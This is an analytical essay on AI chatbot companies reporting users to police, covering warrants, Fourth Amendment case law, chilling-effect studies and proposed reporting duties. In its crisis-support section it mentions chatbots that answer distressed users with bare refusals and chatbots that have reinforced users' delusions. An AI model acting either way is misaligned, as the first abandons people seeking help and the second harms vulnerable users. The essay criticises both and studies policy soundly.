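Later policy changes have not clarified much. xAI updated its privacy policy on October 11 but did not change the relevant provisions. Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on November 12. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes new examples and rules on matters such as deceptive campaigns and high-risk uses. Cheon and colleagues read the policy before it took effect and found no conditions for reporting users to outsiders.

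### What the policies leave out about practice

A company's staff may report users more or less readily than its written policy suggests. Police records give a partial view of how Anthropic uses its discretion. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard, counts at least nine reports to the city's police in 2026 about threats to the company's staff or offices. Five were about messages typed to Claude or to customer support. In all five, Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, even when its security staff doubted that the threat was credible.

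Some of these reports are hard to reconcile with the emergency exception. The person who mentioned explosives had promised to arrive that afternoon, but Anthropic filed its report the next day, and its analyst told police he did not find the threat credible. In August a user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 and had the chief executive "in his sights", though he later said he had been joking. Brinsa reports that the user sent the message on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday morning.

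Anthropic may have relied on the exception for protecting its own rights or property, or on the broad terms its users had accepted. It was also the apparent victim in these cases, and most employers would want the police to have a record of a threat to shoot their staff. The reports therefore don't show how it handles threats to strangers, where it would have less self-interest in acting.

The records also show a company checking a user's background before speaking to police, which could make referrals more accurate. In June an Oklahoma man who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check and found a criminal history involving violence, which helped persuade him that the threat was credible. The policy passages that Cheon and colleagues reproduce do not mention that a company might run background checks on users.

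## Government demands for chat records

Companies have wide discretion over referrals but much less over government demands, which can concern any crime, from a planned shooting to securities fraud.

### What investigators can obtain, and what they must show

The Stored Communications Act generally requires stronger evidence for more revealing data.

| Instrument | What it obtains | What investigators must show | Who decides |
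|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Account details, such as name, email address and payment information | Relevance to an investigation | Usually no judge |
| Court order | Other account records, but not the conversations | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | A judge |
| Search warrant | Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | A judge |
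| Emergency request | Whatever the company agrees to disclose | A danger of death or serious injury, and no time for ordinary legal process | The company |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but the company must keep a copy of what it holds | Nothing | Nobody |

Suppose the warehouse worker's supervisor finds an anonymous threat on his windscreen, and detectives suspect the worker. They could use a subpoena to get the worker's name and payment details from OpenAI, but they would need a warrant to get his message about his father's rifle. To get the warrant, they would have to persuade a judge with evidence from outside the chat. In a referral, the police see the chat first and look for other evidence afterwards.

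The warrant rule for conversations comes partly from company policy. The Act lets investigators obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order if they notify the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that obtaining emails without a warrant in this way was unconstitutional, but that court's rulings are binding in only four states. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations anyway. It also requires the request to identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period. Most European users contract with OpenAI's Irish company, so French police seeking a Strasbourg user's chats would usually have to go through the Irish legal system.

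OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Investigators can ask a judge to forbid notice, and a suspect who doesn't know about a warrant can't challenge it.

A defendant named Kim, charged with securities fraud in Manhattan, knew about the warrant for his ChatGPT records. In June 2026 his lawyers asked the court to block it, arguing that it was too broad and would expose his communications with them. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. She then let the warrant stand, according to two lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*. Kim can still claim that particular items are privileged, but another judge of the same court had already rejected a privilege claim over a defendant's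 exchanges with an AI in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026).

### How many demands companies receive

OpenAI received 794 demands in the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many as in the second half of 2024. The figures in brackets are the number of demands that led OpenAI to disclose data. It has not given that number for 2026.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
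|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The number of ChatGPT users grew a lot over this period, but less than elevenfold, so the increase in demands more likely reflects investigators learning what they can get. Google received its first warrant for data on phones near a crime scene in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) predicted similar growth for OpenAI, on the grounds that when companies keep data, investigators will come to ask for it.

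In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. A year earlier, it disclosed data for about three-quarters of each. When a request produced no data, OpenAI may have objected to it or found no matching account. These figures exclude secret national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for late 2025.

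OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. This is some evidence that the company doesn't hand over data whenever an officer mentions danger, though ten requests are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI now contacts the police about users more often than the police ask it for conversations. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, while content requests averaged 73 a quarter in the first half of the year. The figures cover different periods, and some warrants probably followed referrals. Still, for anyone worried about chats reaching the police, the company's own referrals matter at least as much as warrants.

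Other companies' figures are much smaller or harder to interpret. Anthropic recorded no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and 20 non-content requests. It provided data in response to both content requests and seven of the non-content requests. Microsoft receives more than 50,000 law enforcement demands a year, but that total covers all its services, so it doesn't show how many concern the Copilot chatbot.

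None of these numbers include chats that police read on a suspect's own phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which officers found ChatGPT messages about smashing windscreens without needing the company's help, because the suspect gave them his passcode.

### Does the Constitution protect a stored chat?

If the Fourth Amendment protects chats, the police need a warrant regardless of what the statute or a company's policy allows. The main obstacle to that protection is the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment does not cover information a person gives to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records, reasoning that customers take the risk that the bank will pass their information to the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended it to the phone numbers a person dials. Applied literally,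 the doctrine would leave everything typed to ChatGPT unprotected, because the user has given it to OpenAI.

In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court made an exception for phone location records, which investigators had obtained with a court order instead of a warrant. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone produces them automatically and is hard to live without.

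Chats are plainly revealing too, but people can live without a chatbot and they type each prompt deliberately.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made that difference matter less. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine of them, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that Chatrie had no right to privacy in the data because he had chosen to turn on Google's Location History, which about two-thirds of account holders had not turned on.

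The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in June 2026. It reasoned that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, and that they don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It also compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

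A chat log resembles those documents more closely than a location record does. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it the purest example of the private journal the Court described. But they warn that *Chatrie* is about location and doesn't by itself establish a right to privacy in prompts. They rely on *Warshak* for that right, because people write prompts and entrust them to a provider, as they do with emails.

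Prosecutors could draw counterarguments from the judges' disagreement. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why Chatrie had not "truly shared" his location with Google if bank customers have shared their records. Justice Alito, in dissent, would have applied the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had opted in. A court that reads *Chatrie* narrowly could apply the same reasoning to someone who opens an account with a chatbot company and types out a confession.

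The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs. It compares them to emails and handwritten diaries, and cites prompts people would want to keep from the government, such as "how to escape an abusive relationship". It also wants companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying and publish the number of demands they receive. The law is less certain than EFF claims, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on chatbot conversations, but EFF has the stronger position after *Chatrie*.

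Safety scanning could weaken that position. The *Warshak* court said that a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor their emails. OpenAI tells users that its software looks for dangerous conversations and that staff may read them. A prosecutor could argue that users who accept those terms don't expect privacy. The best answer is that letting a safety team look for threats is different from letting detectives read everything. *Chatrie* supports this answer because the Court protected customers' location data even though Google, too, used the data for its own purposes.

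### Warrants for everyone who typed the same thing

The warrant in *Chatrie* was a "reverse" warrant. Police had a crime but no suspect, so they asked a company to search its users' data to find one. Police use reverse keyword warrants to do the same with internet searches, for example by asking Google who looked up the address of a burned house. With a reverse-prompt warrant, they would ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who had typed a particular prompt.

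The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's data, unsealed in Maine in autumn 2025, was very narrow. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. They knew only his username. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and shared the reply. The warrant required OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt on about April 18, 2025 and received that response. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government later arrested a suspect.

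The Congressional Research Service says this may be the first reverse chatbot warrant, while Suarez and Mieczkowski call it a targeted demand. Both descriptions are reasonable. The agents didn't know the man's name, but they knew that one particular person had typed those words, and they had evidence against him from other sources. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because it was very unlikely to identify anyone else.

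A warrant based on a common prompt could identify many people who had nothing to do with the crime. Pfefferkorn points out that a warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a suspected arson could identify the arsonist, but also party guests or someone delivering a pizza. If police investigating a shooting requested the records of everyone who had asked ChatGPT how to stop an AR-15 from jamming, the list would include the Mother Jones reporter who tested its safeguards, and probably many sport shooters. Officers would then have to investigate these people to find out which of them were connected to the shooting.

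The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that obtaining the location data was a search, but it left open whether such warrants are lawful. The lower court must decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause behind it at each step. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, went further, writing that the last two steps were invalid because the police, rather than a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. The police first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the number only because Google insisted.

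Lower courts had already disagreed. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that warrants like the one in *Chatrie* are general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment was written to prohibit. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's supreme court found that the state constitution protects search histories, and that judges must review warrants for them with special care because searches involve free expression. But it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The same good-faith exception will probably keep Chatrie from benefiting from the Supreme Court's ruling, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). So a successful challenge to the first broad reverse-prompt warrant might help only later users.

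Law professor Paul Ohm, cited in Stanford CIS (2026), argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches at all. OpenAI requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which also seems to rule out broad requests, but a company policy can't override a valid court order.

A company that already scans everyone's conversations for plans for violence would find it hard to convince a judge that it has no practical way to search them. A broad reverse-prompt warrant seeks everyone who asked a chatbot about a given subject. People rarely phrase a question in exactly the same way, so carrying out the warrant would require software that recognises meaning, as safety classifiers do. No public case shows a court ordering a company to use its classifiers this way, but building them makes such an order easier to request.

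### Chats as evidence after a crime

In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, 29, with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes the prosecutors' use of his ChatGPT history, which included images he had generated of a burning city and a question about whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. According to the prosecutors, he typed the question while on the phone to 911 to report the fire.

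That question came when the fire was already burning, so even a perfect detector would have flagged it too late to prevent the fire. The images came earlier, but many people ask chatbots for pictures of disasters, and no sensible referral threshold would cover such requests. The chats became useful only after the fire had started and investigators had identified someone who had been near it.

Chat logs are also more useful after a crime, when investigators have fewer people to consider. Suppose five people are equally likely to have lit a fire, and an arsonist is ten times as likely as an innocent person to ask a chatbot about blame. If one of the five asked the question, the probability that he did it would rise from 20% to about 71%. For a random user with a one in 900,000 chance of being an attacker, the same evidence would raise that chance only to one in 90,000. Chat logs can therefore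 be valuable in court but almost useless for screening the public, so successful prosecutions that rely on them are weak evidence that scanning would work.

Chat logs can mislead even in court. Someone who set a fire and wanted an excuse could ask the cigarette question, but so could a smoker who feared that he had caused one by accident. Malkin mentions an 18-year-old in Virginia, later sentenced to 25 years for murder, who had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property "with hostile intent". A nervous homeowner could ask the same thing, but jurors who already know that someone has died may struggle to imagine an innocent reason for the question.

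### Deleted chats and data kept for safety

Police can use a preservation request to keep a user's chats from being lost if the user deletes them. At an officer's request, and without a judge's approval, OpenAI will keep a copy of the user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the officer asks again. This gives investigators time to seek a warrant. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI's published counts don't include such requests. A preservation request can't recover data the company has already erased, so a user who deletes a chat early enough may still keep it from the police.

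Courts in civil cases can also stop companies from deleting chats. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have erased, including deleted and "temporary" ones. The court later narrowed the order, but the chats already saved remained available. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), a judge in January 2026 upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations out of the tens of billions it keeps. Nearly all of those 20 million belonged to people with no part in the dispute.

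Safety monitoring adds to what investigators can obtain. To notice a danger that builds up over weeks, a company has to keep old conversations or notes about them. Such notes include OpenAI's safety summaries and would include a reviewer's assessment of a flagged user. They contain judgements about the user as well as the user's own words. It is unclear whether they count as content, which requires a warrant, or as account records, which may not. A detective might give too much weight to a note that a user seemed dangerous, which would be especially misleading if the software had mistaken a short story for a real threat.

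The Stored Communications Act does not restrict data kept for safety to cases about safety. Kim's case is about securities fraud, and the Sherlock Holmes prompt was unrelated to the crime under investigation. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or a user's immigration status. A company could collect records to stop shootings and later have to hand them over to a prosecutor enforcing a law that many of its users oppose.

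The surest protection against these demands is for the company not to have the data. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Chatbots whose makers cannot read the conversations would protect users even more. A company that keeps readable chats can still reduce how much it could be made to hand over by deleting unflagged conversations quickly and setting a fixed expiry date for safety notes.

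However, deleting chats quickly can make prevention harder. If OpenAI had erased the chats from the account it closed in June 2025, investigators could not have examined them after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company could not have checked whether its threshold was wrong. To count the attackers a company missed, outsiders need some of the records that civil liberties groups want it to delete.

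## Studies of how surveillance changes what people say

Users who expect a company to pass their conversations to the police may stop typing lawful messages. Researchers call this a chilling effect: people avoid lawful speech, reading or help-seeking because they fear being watched. It is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people decided not to ask, so most studies look at how behaviour changed after people learned that someone was watching.

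### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. PRISM was already several years old, so a sudden change in people's behaviour that month would be a response to the news about it.

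Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a change on Wikipedia. He counted monthly views of 48 English articles from January 2012 to August 2014, a total of 81 million views. The topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after them:

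views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so c measures a sudden drop or jump, and d measures a change in the trend.

The model showed an immediate drop of over 30%, but the article on Hamas distorted the totals because it drew huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and a slow monthly rise turned into a slow decline. English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points beyond the general decline. For the 30 articles on the most sensitive topics, that difference was about 11 points. Articles on security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as *Game of Thrones* showed no statistically significant drop.

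The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the method but noted that the data covered only desktop computers, when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain some of the slow decline after June 2013, but not a sudden drop in one month.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the government paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticise it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that 35 of the 48 articles had their highest monthly views before May 2013, so their decline from that peak began before the disclosures. Salzberg objected that Penney's model assumes a single break in June 2013 and could therefore show a drop there even if the decline had started earlier. He also found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018.

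Salzberg also complained that only half of the monthly totals fell inside Penney's 95% confidence interval. This criticism is weaker, because a confidence interval around a trend line shows how uncertain the line is and need not contain 95% of the individual months.

Penney (2019) answered in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that researchers usually combine the data in such studies because views of single articles fluctuate so much. He added that Salzberg had illustrated his case with the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which people had rated among the least sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June 2013 and then fell.

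News about bombs would also affect those four articles most. Combined views of the terrorism articles, leaving out Hamas, peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. If curiosity about bombs was still unusually high in May, part of the June drop was a return to normal. Comparing them with the comparison articles doesn't rule this out, because a bombing would not greatly increase views of an article about bridges. An immediate chilling effect of around 10% is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the evidence that it lasted is weak. According to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, the lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to hear it.

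Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) instead tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend. After the disclosures, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Penney's article gives this result as 5%, apparently from a different draft of the paper. In the United States, the fall was mostly limited to terms that could cause trouble with the government, while people in the other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

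Google publishes search volumes only as an index from 0 to 100, so the study cannot show how many searches people avoided. Google also had a small share of the search market in China and South Korea, two of the eleven countries studied. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a blog post about an early draft of the study, described the change as small but definite and called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

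The Google and Wikipedia results are only partly independent, because both studies use the same month and draw on the same government list of keywords. But a fall on two websites is harder to attribute to a quirk in one site's traffic.

### What people say they would do, and what they do

Surveys suggest much larger effects. In a 2017 study, 78% of American internet users said that government surveillance chilled their online speech, according to Wikimedia Foundation slides that evidently describe Penney's follow-up survey. People who were more aware of news about surveillance reported a stronger effect. The survey asked about hypothetical situations, and people can easily overestimate how carefully they would behave. In a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, which asked members what they had already done, 28% of those who replied said they had censored themselves.

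The raters in Penney's 2016 study seem less worried about surveillance than his summary suggests. The 415 raters were asked how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62. Penney reads this as a sign that surveillance would lead people to avoid the topics, because it was higher than their ratings on his other questions. But it is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so on average the raters leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topics.

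Penney also describes a 2013 experiment in which Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert measured behaviour directly. They found that the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not make people value their privacy more or behave more conventionally. However, participants could choose whether to accept publicity, so those who accepted it may already have been people who follow social norms. The experiment also tested only the risk of embarrassment, a much milder threat than a visit from the police.

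Another study suggests that people get used to surveillance. Sören Preibusch looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, software that hides a person's identity online, between May 2013 and January 2014. People changed their behaviour after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly". Bing's users may differ from other people, and the data cover only a few months.

People could react more strongly to chatbot referrals than to the surveillance in these studies. Penney notes that there was little evidence that anyone was prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, so the readers he studied mostly had a vague risk to fear. ChatGPT and Claude users can read about named people police arrested after a company reported them. A new arrest every few months could also keep the fear from fading the way it did after 2013.

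### Patients who hide dangerous thoughts

Confiding in a chatbot is more like talking to a therapist than like searching for "dirty bomb," because people tell therapists things they hide elsewhere and therapists may have to act on what they hear.

In 2019 Julie Richards and colleagues published interviews with people who had attempted suicide shortly after reporting no suicidal thoughts on a medical questionnaire. Some said they had not been having such thoughts when they answered. Others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. The study was small and included only people who later attempted suicide, so it helps explain why patients hide suicidal thoughts but can't show how many do.

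Most of the evidence on whether people withhold violent thoughts comes from therapists. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, cites a 1978 survey in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence since courts began requiring therapists to warn potential victims. In a 1993 survey, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards acknowledges that therapists have a reason to exaggerate this problem, because the duty to warn exposes them to lawsuits. Therapists also can't observe what patients don't tell them.

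### Mandatory warnings and the homicide rate

If patients stop talking about violence, or stop going to therapy, some may become more dangerous. California's *Tarasoff* ruling of 1976 made therapists responsible for protecting people their patients threatened. American states then adopted different rules, some requiring therapists to act and others only allowing them to break confidentiality. To test whether these rules affected violence, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states and estimated that the mandatory laws raised the rate by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

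The 2011 version of the study, a chapter of Edwards's dissertation, uses yearly data from 1981 to 2003 and a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself before and after a change in the law. This removes the influence of anything about a state that stays the same. The model also accounts for national changes from year to year, a separate trend in each state, and factors such as income, unemployment, police spending and other crime. States whose rules didn't change during those years don't contribute to the main estimate. California is one of them because its duty was already in place in 1981.

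Several checks support the result. The effect was about seven percentage points larger for homicides in which the victim was not a stranger, as one would expect from laws that usually apply only when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Homicide rates did not start to rise before the laws passed. The laws also had little apparent effect on car theft, larceny or robbery. Of 30 estimates for these crimes, three were statistically significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

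Edwards suggests several possible mechanisms. Patients who learn of the duty might hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment. Therapists might turn away risky patients to protect themselves from liability, or avoid asking questions whose answers would oblige them to act. The study doesn't establish whether any of these happens, because it has no data on what patients said or who left treatment.

The size of the effect is hard to explain. Edwards cites British research in which about 10% of homicides involved a perpetrator who had recently been in contact with mental health services. If the American share were the same, people with such recent contact would have to commit about 50% more homicides to raise the total by 5%. Edwards points out that the relevant group is larger, because it also includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. Even so, a rule about what therapists must do after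 a threat would need a very powerful effect on their patients.

The timing of the laws is another problem. Of the 32 mandatory duties in Edwards's dissertation, 18 date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities and driving up homicides. The epidemic didn't reach every state at once, so national year effects can't fully account for it. Edwards tried to control for it with cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but acknowledged that good national measures of crack use are scarce. If crack arrived in some states at about the time they passed these laws, the estimated effect of the laws could include killings related to drugs.

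Economists have also found that this kind of model can be unreliable when states adopt a law at different times, because it partly compares states that have just adopted the law with states that adopted it years earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, the earlier adopters are a poor baseline, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Edwards found somewhat larger effects in later years, although the difference was not statistically significant.

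Classifying the laws is difficult too, because some states have no statute and their courts have only hinted at a rule. By one later count of Edwards's data, 33 states had a mandatory duty, while Herbert and colleagues counted 27 in a 2002 review. Reclassifying several states could change the result.

The study is still the most direct test of whether forced disclosure can backfire, because it measures deaths instead of attitudes. It gives reason to worry about mandatory reporting, but the 5% figure is too uncertain to apply to chatbots. Edwards found no clear effect in either direction for laws that only permitted warnings. This inconclusive result is more relevant to the current practice of American chatbot companies, which are allowed but not required to report threats.

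Patients may also be more aware of the rules than chatbot users are. In a survey that Edwards cites, 86% of psychologists knew about the duty to warn, and psychologists have an incentive to tell patients about it at the start of treatment. A chatbot company can put the same warning in a policy that few users read.

### What people tell chatbots

In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues examined real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed users. People weighed privacy against convenience and useful answers, but many misunderstood what happened to their data. Human-like replies also encouraged them to reveal more. A user might therefore be very open with a chatbot without having decided that the company can be trusted.

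Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in 2025. About four in five considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet nearly half said they had discussed their health with one. Participants also judged invented cases in which a company shared a conversation with someone else. The main result, as Cheon and colleagues summarise it, was that acceptance depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details.

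A referral to the police usually meets neither of these conditions. It has to identify the user, and the company sends it without asking him at the time, though the company may argue that he consented by accepting its terms. But people who object to a company sharing a conversation with advertisers or researchers might accept a referral that could save someone's life. The findings suggest that users would want a clear explanation beforehand, but not that they would reject all referrals.

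There is little direct evidence on how many users know that staff may read their chats. The Florida woman who called Claude her diary presumably did not expect anyone to read it. No published survey seems to have measured how openly people talked to chatbots before and after the referrals of 2026 became public. A survey taken only afterwards would be less useful, because people who distrust chatbots for other reasons may also say they worry about the police.

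Company usage figures wouldn't show whether surveillance changes what people tell chatbots, either. The number of ChatGPT users kept growing through 2026, but people can stop mentioning their violent thoughts and still ask for recipes and homework help. A company could look for a drop in conversations about violent thoughts after a widely reported arrest, but it would have to allow for users who switched to coded language or fiction, because its software would count them as having stopped.

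### Can a chatbot calm someone down?

The case for protecting candour depends partly on whether talking to a chatbot helps people. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that it can. They cite estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. They object to chatbots answering a person in crisis with a refusal or a standard hotline number, because a teenager opening up for the first time might feel rejected and not try again.

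One proposal is for chatbots to act more like "community helpers", the teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who learn to recognise a crisis, listen and help people find care. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, keep talking while it suggested help, and perhaps let the user practise a call to a crisis line. It would also be open about its privacy practices. If those include referrals to the police, users who are told this might stop talking.

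The evidence that this would work is limited. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside services. In another survey, users described chatbots as comforting, affordable and private. These answers show what users value, but not whether a chatbot prevented harm. People whom a chatbot made worse may also be less likely to take part in surveys, which can't include anyone who died. Kaveladze and colleagues' article is a position paper, and several of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft.

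It also concerns suicide and distress, not planned violence. A suicidal person often has mixed feelings about dying and may welcome a reason to wait. A man who hates his former supervisor may want someone to agree with him, and chatbots have sometimes reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly recommended professional help to Jesse Van Rootselaar before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Such advice therefore isn't always enough, though one case can't show that it never works.

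### Silence, deterrence and the balance between them

Fear of the police might stop the warehouse worker from confiding in ChatGPT, and then neither the chatbot nor the company could step in. But the same fear might make him give up the plan, or keep him from getting advice that would make an attack easier. He might also take his questions to another chatbot, perhaps one that runs on his own computer, where no company can see them.

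| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who fear surveillance read and search less | Measured on Wikipedia and Google, though other explanations remain |
| Chatbot users who fear a report confide less | Inferred from other settings |
| A person who stays silent misses help that would have prevented an attack | Inferred |
| A person who fears a report abandons an attack | Inferred |
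| A person who fears a report plans it elsewhere | Inferred |

The closest thing to evidence for the last row is Van Rootselaar's remark that she would use a different AI, but she was complaining about ChatGPT's cautious answers, not about reporting. Few people changed search engines after the Snowden disclosures. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, which promises more privacy than Google, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Someone planning a murder has a much stronger reason to switch than an ordinary user, so attackers would probably switch at a higher rate.

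The Wikipedia and Google studies can't show deterrence either. They count page views and searches, and almost everyone who reads about car bombs is harmless. If one attacker in a million readers gave up a plan in June 2013, the data would look the same as if no one had. Surveillance may also scare away casual readers most easily, while people who need the information for an attack keep looking.

A simple calculation shows what the balance depends on. Take the future attackers who would confide in a chatbot if they had no fear of a report. Let k be the share whom the chatbot's replies alone would stop. Once the company starts to report users, a share c of these attackers fall silent, and nothing stops them. Among those who still confide, referrals stop a further share r. Reporting then prevents more attacks than it causes if (1 − c) × (k + r) is greater than k, which rearranges to:

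c < r / (k + r)

If chatbots stop 5% of would-be attackers and referrals would stop another 10%, reporting would do more harm than good only if more than two-thirds of them fell silent. If chatbots stop 20% and referrals would stop only another 1%, that threshold drops to about 5%, and a chilling effect of 10%, similar to the estimate for Wikipedia, would make reporting counterproductive. Nobody has measured any of these three rates, so people who disagree about reporting may be assuming different values for them.

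The calculation leaves out attackers who would give up their plans for fear of being reported. Counting them would strengthen the case for reporting. It also leaves out everyone who is not planning an attack, including suicidal users, who far outnumber attackers. A suicidal adult who has heard only that ChatGPT reports people may not know that OpenAI treats suicidal adults differently. If he hides his thoughts and dies by suicide, his death will not appear in any count of attacks that reporting did or did not prevent.

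## Proposals to require, limit or prevent reporting

Governments are choosing between proposals without knowing how many dangerous users would stop talking openly to chatbots if companies had to report them. Some proposals would require companies to report certain users. Others would regulate how companies decide whether to report, or would refer users to someone other than the police. The proposal that protects privacy most would prevent companies from reading the conversations.

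### A reporting duty like the one for banks

Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, has proposed requiring chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. Employees would report conversations they found suspicious, without having to conclude that the user was about to attack someone. Marple thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, according to The Star.

He also argues that companies have a motive to stay silent, because a report can reveal that the chatbot helped with the planning. OpenAI says it is cautious because a police interrogation is distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless. Both explanations may be true, and a duty to report would take the decision away from a company with a stake in it.

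An explosion in Las Vegas shows what a broad duty to report might cover. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier from Colorado, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fuel and fireworks outside the Trump hotel, and the blast injured seven bystanders. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. OpenAI found the chats only after police had named him. He didn't state an intention to hurt anyone in any of the questions made public, so a rule limited to imminent threats would probably not have required OpenAI to report him. A rule based on suspicion might have, because of the combination of questions, although people who use Tannerite for target practice ask some of the same things.

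Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, objects that more reports could overwhelm the police, who can do little with reports that aren't timely, relevant and actionable. Banks file millions of reports, and only a small share seems to lead to an investigation, which supports his objection. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab adds that the comparison with banks is misleading. A bank examines a transaction, but a chatbot company would have to interpret a user's words and predict what the user will do, usually without knowing their medical history or whether they own a gun.

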